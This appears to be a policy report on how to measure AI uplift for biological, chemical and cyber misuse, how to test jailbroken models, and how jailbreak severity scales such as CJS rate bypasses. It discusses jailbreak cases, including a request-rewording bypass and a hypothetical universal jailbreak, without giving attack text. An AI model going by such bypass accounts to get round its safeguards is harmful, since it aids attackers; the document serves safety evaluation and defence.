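Finding no significant difference does not necessarily show that a model is harmless. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of 77 people with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without them. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting people's chance of success by about three-quarters to the models multiplying it by about two and a half.

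The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of about 22 percentage points and a ratio of 2.1. A rough calculation from the same counts puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 points, though the result does not exclude a ratio of 2.1. A developer could accurately cite this trial as evidence against a large jump in novices' success at these tasks, but could not use it to show that AI models had failed to double a small chance of success. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

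Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for this reason. In these tests, researchers decide in advance how much uplift would matter, and call the model safe only if the whole plausible range of uplift falls below that limit. The laboratory trial would probably pass if the limit were a gain of 10 percentage points, and would fail if it were a doubling.

Even a precise null result from a large study applies only to the tasks, people and models in that study. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on other routes. A jailbreak might also give attackers access to a newer model than the one tested.

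### Faster substitutes

Developers and governments have quicker ways to estimate uplift, but none of them measures it directly.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | The model can complete a task with little or no human help. | Whether a person could succeed with the model where it fails alone. | Hours to days |
| Expert red-teaming | At least one harmful use is possible. | How often ordinary attackers would manage it. | Days to about two weeks |
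| Expert review of transcripts | The answers are correct, complete and detailed enough to use. | Whether a novice could follow them. | Days to about two weeks |
| Matched comparison between models | One model does better or worse than another on the same tasks. | How much either one helps a person. | Days |
| Human uplift trial | How much access to the model changes people's results. | Other tasks, people and models. | Usually months |

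The times for the quicker methods roughly follow the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It describes industry practice before a model's release, so a team starting from nothing during a dispute may take longer.

Success on automated tasks can be very strong evidence that a model helps attackers. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. A study doesn't need a control group to show that such a tool would help a novice who could not solve the challenges alone. Failure is weaker evidence that a model doesn't help. When Yu and colleagues let an AI agent work on its own, it never gained a foothold inside the target's internal network,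 but people using the same AI found weaknesses there more often than people without it. A model may also score badly because it refuses to try, so testers need a version that rarely refuses.

Gupta and colleagues say red-teaming provides "existence proofs of dangerous capabilities", which by themselves don't show a systematic effect across a population. Likewise, the report by Amazon's researchers that began the Fable 5 dispute could prove that someone had got certain output from the model, but not how many attackers would benefit or by how much.

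Experts are good at spotting useless answers, but they can overestimate how much good instructions help. In Gupta and colleagues' study, reviewers rated some of the model's help as expert-level for each of the four kinds of weapon, but in the comparison with a control group, only radiological planning met the team's standard for material uplift. Reviewing transcripts alone would have suggested a wider danger.

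### Four groups for a jailbreak dispute

An ordinary uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't. This isn't enough to settle a jailbreak dispute, because even if people with a jailbroken model do better than people with other tools, they might have done just as well with the model's safeguards working. A trial with four groups can show whether the jailbreak made a difference. Every group gets the best other tools. One group gets nothing more, and the other three each get one version of the model as well, either with its safeguards working, jailbroken, or with no safeguards.

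Suppose the completion rates are 10% with other tools alone, 15% with the safeguarded model, 20% with the jailbroken model and 40% with the unsafeguarded model.

| Comparison | What the difference shows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools and safeguarded model | Uplift that would remain after a perfect repair | 5 points |
| Safeguarded and jailbroken models | What the jailbreak adds | 5 points |
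| Other tools and jailbroken model | Total uplift available to someone with the jailbreak | 10 points |
| Jailbroken and unsafeguarded models | What the safeguards still hold back | 20 points |
| Safeguarded and unsafeguarded models | What the safeguards hold back when they work | 25 points |
| Other tools and unsafeguarded model | The most that any jailbreak is likely to provide | 30 points |

In this example, completely fixing the jailbreak would remove only half of the uplift available to someone using it. Withdrawing the model would remove all of it, but would also take away help that the developer had knowingly allowed. Without a safeguarded group in the trial, researchers would wrongly attribute the full 10 points to the jailbreak.

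These comparisons need very different numbers of people. About 30 people per group would be enough to tell 10% from 40%, but telling 15% from 20% would take about 900. A trial with 200 per group could reliably detect the jailbroken model's total uplift but would often miss the part that the jailbreak added. Having six possible comparisons also raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck, so researchers should choose the most important one in advance and name it in the study plan.

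The jailbroken group should receive the technique ready to use, with instructions, as an attacker who bought it might. The trial then measures the danger once the technique is in circulation, and researchers can separately estimate how hard it is to discover. People in the safeguarded group may find ways around refusals on their own. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. Analysts should still count anyone who finds a bypass as part of the safeguarded group, because that group's results should include whatever people manage to get from the public model.

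### What testers can do in days

RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, much longer than the 18 days that the government's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted. RAND's report appeared at the end of May, but by April newer models could already solve the challenges that nearly all of the trial's participants had failed. The available models can also change during a trial. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. In a jailbreak dispute, the developer will want to repair the safeguard at once, so it would have to keep the vulnerable version in a secure setting for testers.

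A staged series of tests would produce useful evidence sooner. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar order for assessing new models, with quick comparisons first and realistic simulations of an attack only if the earlier tests leave doubt. Once testers have confirmed the bypass, the stages could be:

1. **Days 1 to 2.** Testers run the unsafeguarded model and the best alternative on automated tasks that match the alleged danger, including difficult ones. If the unsafeguarded model has no meaningful advantage, the testers can stop.
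2. **Days 3 to 5.** If it has an advantage, they run the safeguarded and jailbroken models on the same tasks. This is the four-group design without human participants, and it supplies the scores for the recovered-capability formula.
3. **The first two weeks.** Specialists try the technique on harder targets, and other experts review the transcripts without knowing which system produced them. For cyberattacks, a small human trial may also be possible. RAND's participants had eight hours for their challenges, so if organisers already had tasks and vetted participants, they could test 30 people in each of two groups within days.
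4. **The following months.** If the answer still matters, researchers run the full trial with all four groups.

The developer would have to supply the unsafeguarded model on the first day. The Frontier Model Forum already considers it good practice to keep a version with few refusals for testing, so a large developer may have one ready. Biology is harder to fit into this timetable because growing cells takes weeks, although experts can review a laboratory procedure within days.

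The full trial would probably finish too late to settle the dispute that prompted it, but it could improve the quick tests used in the next dispute. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to human uplift, then using a new model's scores to predict its uplift. Such predictions could fail when people start using AI in a new way. RAND's trial measured people consulting chatbots, and its results would have been little help in predicting how easily an agent could solve the same challenges a few months later.

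## What have uplift studies found, and do they apply to jailbroken models?

Published trials have found that AI models help people considerably with written plans and computer-based problems, but much less clearly with laboratory work. Few trials have studied people using AI for hacking, and newer models have already surpassed those tested in the largest one. None of these trials was designed to test a jailbroken model. Participants used either ordinary public models or versions with some or all safeguards removed, so applying the results to a jailbroken model requires further argument.

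### Written plans and computer-based biology

RAND and OpenAI published the best-known early trials in 2024. Both asked people to plan biological attacks with and without a language model, and neither found a statistically significant difference. In OpenAI's trial of 50 experts and 50 students, access to the model raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students. RAND's participants used public models, which refused some requests, while OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

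Anthropic's 2025 trial affected how the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the trial in the model's system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. On average, the control group scored 25%, the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 1.70 times), and the group using Opus 4 scored 63% (2.53 times). But every participant made critical errors.

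In its threat analysis, Anthropic had classed uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but the company judged the result too close to that threshold to rule out danger and released the model with stricter protections. That was sensible, because the groups were small and the plausible range for the ratio extends above 2.8, whether the margin of 13 percentage points that Anthropic gave for both averages is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. No model could have reached the threshold of 5 times, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have amounted to uplift of only 4 times.

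Few developers were running such trials at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven companies, listed this trial and none from the other six companies. The later Amazon-led study of 527 novices found material uplift only for radiological attack plans.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The study came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI models and with the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with models or without. Participants could consult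 several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer in each group. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

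AI made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design problem, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so people had to interpret the method but not find it. If they are right, much of the models' value on such tasks comes from finding the right information.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

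Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, tested whether this kind of help carries over to a real laboratory. The main result, discussed earlier, was 4 completions out of 77 with AI and 5 out of 76 without. It could not rule out a doubling of the completion rate with AI, and the trial's other measures suggest a modest benefit.

Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions for these five tasks, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without,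 which was a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups.

The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Pooling all five tasks, the team estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

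Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the main sequence. They also doubted that harm would rise in proportion to uplift in a laboratory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift.

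### Trials with experts

Anthropic mostly recruited people with doctorates for its 2026 trials. To test Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, it gave biologists 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical failure, any of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people using Mythos Preview without its safeguards averaged 4.3 such failures, and ten using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

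In an earlier round, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using Opus 4.6. This may not mean the newer model was worse, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and one or two weak participants can noticeably shift the average of a group of ten.

The models in the June dispute were also tested for uplift. Anthropic gave seven chemists an early version of Mythos 5, again without safeguards, and compared them with three who had only the internet. It reported "significant uplift", which is a strong claim given that the comparison group had only three people. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, also wrote plans for catastrophic biological attacks. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

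A separate exercise paired biologists with AI specialists to design a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease expert outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours with Mythos 5, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, the teams with an expert came out slightly ahead. Every team had the model, so the exercise compares teams with and without an expert but doesn't measure uplift, and the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

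### Human trials of hacking

Randomised trials of hacking with human participants are scarce. The largest is the RAND trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Aguirre and colleagues asked 157 people to complete three simulated attacks and gave half of the participants access to AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technically trained people, but the differences were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack, so the researchers think AI mainly helped them get started.

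DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model running in Claude Code, helped experienced penetration testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues. This matters for disputes about American models because it suggests that hackers already get useful help from a model no American developer controls.

The remaining human evidence is weaker. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice who had an AI hacking tool to 29 people who had entered the same contest a year earlier. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a competition in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but the agents were not assigned at random.

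Because there are so few human trials, evaluators mostly test what models can do alone. The AI Security Institute estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the 8 months it estimated in November 2025. The measure is more useful where an attacker can hand the whole job to a model than where a person still has to do part of the work.

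### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring. Anthropic's Opus 4 trial gave partial credit, and the AI group scored two and a half times as high as the group without it. If the graders had counted only plans without critical errors, both groups would have scored zero. The laboratory trial counted completed sequences and found no difference, although the AI group got further at almost every step. The two trials therefore conflict less than their main results suggest, because in both, AI helped people make progress but didn't clearly help them finish.

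Laboratory studies also expose errors that a written test can miss. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with AI ordered materials sooner than people without it, but were about as likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

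The evidence on who benefits most is mixed. Novices gained more in RAND's hacking trial, but experts gained more in OpenAI's 2024 trial, as did elite teams in the hacking competition. A model may help novices most when they don't know how to begin, and experts most when the task requires catching its mistakes. Anthropic's testers noticed the second pattern with Mythos 5.1, whose errors tended to go uncorrected unless the user knew enough to challenge them.

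Participants' skill with AI matters too, though researchers have not measured it well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices using models, so the novices were failing to get or recognise the models' best answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The amount of use is a poor measure of skill, so better training might still have helped.

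Newer models generally help more. In Anthropic's planning trial, uplift rose from 1.53 times with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 times with Opus 4. How people use a model can matter even more. When Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's attacks to an AI agent instead of a person with a chatbot, the user needed no hacking knowledge and did little beyond restarting stuck processes.

### From an unsafeguarded model to a jailbroken one

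The version of the model that participants used largely determines what a trial can contribute to a jailbreak dispute.

| Trial | Safeguards during the trial | What the comparison group had | Use in a jailbreak dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Removed | Basic internet | Estimates what a complete bypass adds to a written plan |
| Hong and colleagues | Classifiers off | Internet without AI | Estimates what novices gain in a laboratory when classifiers fail |
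| Anthropic, Mythos 5 chemistry | Removed | Internet only | Suggests that a complete bypass would help, but not by how much |
| Zhang and colleagues | On | Internet without AI | Shows what people already get from public models |
| Aguirre and colleagues | On | No AI | Shows the same for hacking |

An unsafeguarded model sets a rough upper limit on how much a jailbreak can help. If people gain nothing from a model with no safeguards, they should gain nothing from a jailbroken one either, provided the trial was large enough to detect a gain that matters. A null result is therefore more useful to a developer than a positive result is to an accuser, who still has to show that the jailbreak unlocks the same help.

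The Opus 4 trial shows how much this could change the verdict. If a jailbreak took users halfway from the control group's 25% to the unsafeguarded group's 63%, they would score 44%, an uplift of 1.76 times. That is close to the 1.70 times from an unsafeguarded Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged not to need the stricter protections. Quoting unsafeguarded Opus 4's 2.53 figure as evidence about this jailbreak would overstate the danger.

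A jailbreak may also work on only some steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, and a person without AI has a 50% chance of completing each. About 6% of such people would complete all four. If an unsafeguarded model raised the chance of completing each step to 80%, about 41% would complete the attack, a gain of 35 percentage points. If a jailbroken model gave the same help on only two steps, 16% would complete it, a gain of about 10 points.

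But a narrow jailbreak can help an attacker a lot if it helps with the hardest step. If three steps each have a 90% chance of success and a fourth has a 5% chance, fewer than 4% of people would finish all four. Raising the fourth step to 50% would let about 36% finish, while making the other three certain would let only 5% finish. Claimants therefore need results for each step, but most trials publish little more than an overall score. The teams that tested Mythos 5 did report results by step, and found that it helped least with acquiring and producing a biological agent, so a jailbreak that unlocked help with everything else would still leave an attacker with that obstacle.

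Testing a model without safeguards gives only an imperfect upper limit on the help a jailbroken model could provide. Anthropic noticed that its version of Mythos 5 without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and did not compare it directly with the finished model. On one automated virology task in the Opus 4 system card, the finished models scored higher than the versions without safeguards. Switching off classifiers, as in the laboratory trial, removes only one safeguard, since the model may still refuse because of its training. In each case, a good jailbreak of the released model could give more help than the trial measured. A skilled attacker could also get more help from the same model than novices with four hours of training did.

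Trials with safeguards on may not show whether participants bypassed them. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely hinder misuse. They based the figure on an automated analysis of what participants wrote. It could include people who never triggered a safeguard because they asked only questions that the developers allowed. In RAND's hacking trial, by contrast, half of the people with AI met refusals.

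These trials differ most from a real dispute in their comparison groups, which had no AI at all, whereas an attacker in 2026 can download a capable model for free. The trials therefore measure how much AI helps people who already have the internet, and probably overstate how much one jailbroken model helps people who already have other models. A trial would support an accuser's claim much better if it compared people using the actual jailbreak with people using the best open-weight model. For a null result to support a developer, the trial would need skilled users, the disputed model without safeguards, and a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude dangerous uplift.

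No published trial closely matches the Fable 5 dispute. The Mythos 5 trials used an early version of the right model, but they covered biology and chemistry, and Amazon's finding was about software flaws. RAND's trial covered hacking, but it used models from 2025.

### How long a result lasts

Null results go out of date quickly. The strongest models in RAND's hacking trial dated from August 2025. By the time the report came out in May 2026, AI agents could already solve every challenge in the trial. If time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, they had roughly quadrupled in those nine months. A developer who accurately quoted the report in July as evidence that AI gives novices little help with hacking would have been drawing a conclusion that was already wrong.

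Positive results stay valid longer, because a model that substantially helped people in 2025 can still do so today. However, its uplift over the alternatives shrinks as other models improve.

Running trials faster would help only up to a point. Four frontier models were released while the laboratory trial was under way, according to a researcher who helped run it, in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to every model. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which Anthropic could do for Fable 5 but the developer of an open-weight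 model could not.

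## How do jailbreak severity ratings work, and can they be trusted?

Officials acted on Amazon's finding within about a day, too soon for any uplift trial to produce a result. A severity rating is quicker. An assessor answers a few standard questions about a jailbreak and converts the answers into a grade that both developers and governments can use. A grade like this is needed because jailbreaks are unlikely to disappear. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

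The scale most relevant to the Fable 5 dispute is Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which Anthropic published in draft that July. Anthropic is writing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, so both the company that reported the June bypass and the company whose model it affected are helping to write the scale. CJS covers only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons would have no CJS rating.

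### How CJS works

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could become a real problem.

| Axis | Question for the assessor | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does one success take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools already give the same help. | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. |
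| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | It works on a single vulnerability. | It works on many different targets or types of attack. |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries. | It works with a single prompt, on the first or second try. |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. |

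Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. For capability gain, assessors consider hacking expertise and give more points if the output helps experts as well as novices. For ease of weaponization, they consider expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could save a veteran hacker weeks of work but be so unreliable that only a very skilled prompter could use it.

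If capability gain is zero, scoring ends and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0, which Anthropic labels "None" or "Informational". Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The levels above zero are low, medium, high and critical, and the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand explains that the highest totals are rated critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

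An assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced one output that is grave on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in very widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it may become much worse when combined with other unresolved weaknesses.

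The ban on lowering a rating stops an assessor who agrees with all four scores from reducing the total because it looks too alarming. A later assessment can still give a lower rating, as it does in Anthropic's Log4Shell example because other tools have improved. Anthropic doesn't say who would decide to raise a rating, and in a dispute the developer and the government might each claim that right.

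### Scoring the Amazon report

Capability gain has a maximum of 4 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below uses the same maximum for the other three axes and gives a total out of 16 rather than a CJS level. The three columns show Anthropic's reading of the facts, a reading in which Fable 5 gave attackers slightly more help than other models, and the most serious reading the public record allows.

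| Axis | Anthropic's reading | A slight gain | Most serious reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 2 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 0 (CJS-0) | 10 | 15 |

On Anthropic's reading, the capability gain is zero because other models found the same flaws, and all eight that the company tested reproduced the exploit demonstration. Log4Shell gets a zero today by the same reasoning. The assessor therefore stops there, without considering how easily anyone could find or use the technique.

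A score of 1 is also defensible. Anthropic published no success rates or counts of false alarms, so Fable 5 may have done the same work more reliably than the weaker models. A score of 1 also fits the criteria Anthropic first outlined on June 30. In a passage that Resilient Cyber reproduces, the company wrote that capability gain would be "low", rather than zero, if weaker models could match the jailbroken one.

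The other axes count once capability gain is above zero. The technique worked on several flaws but only one kind of task, which justifies a middling 2 for breadth. A 3 seems fair for ease of weaponization, because the researchers only had to reword their request but then took several steps by hand. Discoverability gets full marks because the technique was so simple and they found it within two days of the launch.

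The most serious reading comes from David Sacks, who wrote that Amazon had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. If he is right, the technique would offer expert-level help across many kinds of attack and would rate 4 for both capability gain and breadth. Little in the record supports this reading, but it can't be ruled out because neither side published a trial on difficult targets. The best evidence for it is the exploit demonstration. In its July list, Anthropic classes fixing "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign but says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The assessment may therefore depend on whether the assessor looks at the request, which Fable 5 should allow, or at that particular output, which perhaps it should have blocked.

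Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about capability gain. Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have agreed that the technique was easy to find and use, and still have rated it at opposite ends of the scale. The public evidence supports a score of 0 or 1 much better than a score of 4.

In the table, scoring capability gain as 1 instead of 0 raises the total from 0 to 10, because the other three axes then count. Moving from there to the most serious reading adds only 5 more points. The size of the jump depends on how many points each axis carries, but there will always be a jump when a 0 on one axis cancels the others and a 1 does not. A developer therefore has a strong incentive to argue for a 0, and an accuser needs to show only a slight advantage over other tools.

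The discoverability score is also less certain than it looks, because in mid-June the bypass met the descriptions for both 0 and full marks. A technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, as Amazon did with its report, and 4 if almost anyone could find it. Scoring the bypass as confidential would have reduced its total from 10 to 6. The total would have returned to 10 once Katie Moussouris of Luta Security described the technique publicly.

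A discretionary increase in the severity rating might also apply, because Moussouris's view that nobody could cleanly remove the behaviour resembles Anthropic's example of a jailbreak with no near-term fix. It is unclear whether this could raise a finding above CJS-0 after scoring had stopped.

### Scoring a universal jailbreak

Suppose someone discovers a short piece of text that makes a frontier model comply with any request for hacking help. Experienced hackers who use it finish in a day what normally takes them two weeks, and no other available tool gives them comparable help. The text works for every type of attack testers try, usually on the first attempt, and the discoverer posts it on a public forum.

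An assessor would give this jailbreak the maximum score on all four axes: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. It earns the maximum for capability gain because it greatly speeds up experts and the consequences could be severe. The rating is CJS-4 no matter how many points each axis is worth, so the developer and the government would have little to argue about.

If the discoverer instead reported the text privately, discoverability would fall to 0 and the total would drop from 16 to 12. This makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the text soon, but the reporter's silence doesn't stop others from finding it. Earlier in 2026, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Because the institute is a trustworthy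 reporter, the technique would score 0 for discoverability under CJS while the institute kept it confidential, even though another skilled team might have needed only a day to find the same weakness. A better score would depend on how long an independent team would take to rediscover the technique, and would also account for any leak.

The rating could also fall to CJS-0 because a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards. CJS-0 would then be the correct rating for the jailbreak, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as a description of the danger to the public.

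### Scales from the Frontier Model Forum and 0DIN

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, Tom's Hardware, November 10, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, has proposed a rating system that could replace or compete with CJS. The system is modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the CJS axes.

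A severity scale from the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the industry rather than to one developer, so a single company would find it harder to change the rules after a bad result. However, the Forum's members are the companies whose models would be rated. They can already exchange the information that ratings need under an agreement they signed in March 2025, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples.

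0DIN, which buys jailbreaks from researchers, uses a very different scale. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, described in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, rates a technique from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. Software judges an output by searching it for signs of the forbidden content and adding up a weighted score. The output has to score at least 70% before the company will consider paying for the jailbreak.

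The framework began with four tests: making crystal meth, making a nerve agent, reproducing the text of Harry Potter, and censorship of the Tiananmen Square massacre. After a year of submissions, the company decided that these tests missed too much. According to 0DIN's *jef framework expansion giving back to the ai safety community*, the framework now has seven tests, including new ones for fentanyl and anthrax, so it covers chemical and biological weapons, which CJS does not.

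Automatic scoring has the advantage that two people who run the software on the same answer should get the same number. But an answer can contain all the right terms and still describe a procedure that fails. The score also doesn't reflect whether an attacker could have found the same text elsewhere, and a test about Harry Potter measures whether someone crossed a boundary, not physical danger. 0DIN's scale works well for deciding which submissions deserve payment, but it would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model.

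The same fact can raise a jailbreak's rating on one scale and lower it on the other. Suppose a technique gets the same harmful answer from the models of five companies. On 0DIN's scale, this raises the rating because more vendors are affected. On the CJS scale, the developer of any one of the models could argue that the capability gain is small because the other four already provide the same help. Both conclusions are valid, because 0DIN rates a weakness across the industry, while a CJS assessor rates what one more jailbroken model adds.

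### Can anyone add factors that multiply?

The harm from a jailbreak depends on factors that multiply. If 50 people obtain a technique, one in five gets it to work, and each person who succeeds attacks three targets, there will be 30 attacks. Halving any of these figures halves the number of attacks, and if any figure is zero there are none. Adding the figures would give a meaningless answer, so it is reasonable to ask why CJS adds its scores.

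Addition can work if the scores are logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

Suppose each additional point on any axis triples the danger. A jailbreak scoring 4, 1, 1 and 2 is 81 × 3 × 3 × 9, or 6,561, times as dangerous as one scoring 0 on every axis. A jailbreak scoring 2 on each axis is also 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561, times as dangerous. Both scores total 8, so the sum correctly ranks them as equal. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind, since it describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit".

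This also explains why only a zero for capability gain can end the scoring. A zero for breadth means that the technique works on one vulnerability, and a zero for discoverability means that an attacker would struggle to obtain it, so some danger remains in both cases. A zero for capability gain means that the jailbreak gives attackers no added capability, so the added danger is zero however many of them use it. A logarithmic scale cannot represent zero, so it needs a separate rule for this case.

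The defence works only if a point represents about the same multiple on every axis, and Anthropic has offered no evidence that it does. Publishing a secret technique might increase the number of people who have it from two to 20,000. Needing several retries instead of one might take an attacker ten more minutes. If both changes moved a score by the same number of points, the total would understate the danger of publication and overstate the importance of a few retries. Past misuse cases could help set the weights, but developers would first have to collect and compare them.

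Tying the level to capability gain would also reduce the jump between 0 and 1. For example, a jailbreak that scored 1 for capability gain could be capped at CJS-1, barring a discretionary raise. Amazon's bypass would then be at most a low-severity finding on either of the better-supported readings. But such a cap could underrate a jailbreak that slightly helped a great many people. Ransomware gangs, for instance, might gain more from a small saving on every attack than from one brilliant exploit.

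### Would two assessors reach the same rating?

A rating is useful in a dispute only if people with different employers tend to agree on it. Anthropic's explanation of the draft reports no test of this, and research on simpler questions gives reason for caution. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes even judging whether a jailbreak succeeded as an unresolved problem, and found that existing methods often misread answers and produce inconsistent results. CJS assessors have to judge whether an answer is harmful and then make several harder judgements, and as the FAR.AI and Franco studies showed, verdicts on harmfulness alone can change a great deal when a second person or model reviews them.

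Small disagreements accumulate when assessors add scores. Suppose two assessors each give the correct score on an axis 80% of the time, and otherwise give one point too many or too few. Their totals over four axes will match only about a third of the time, but will be within one point of each other 78% of the time. Grouping totals into levels hides many of these differences, so such errors might be tolerable.

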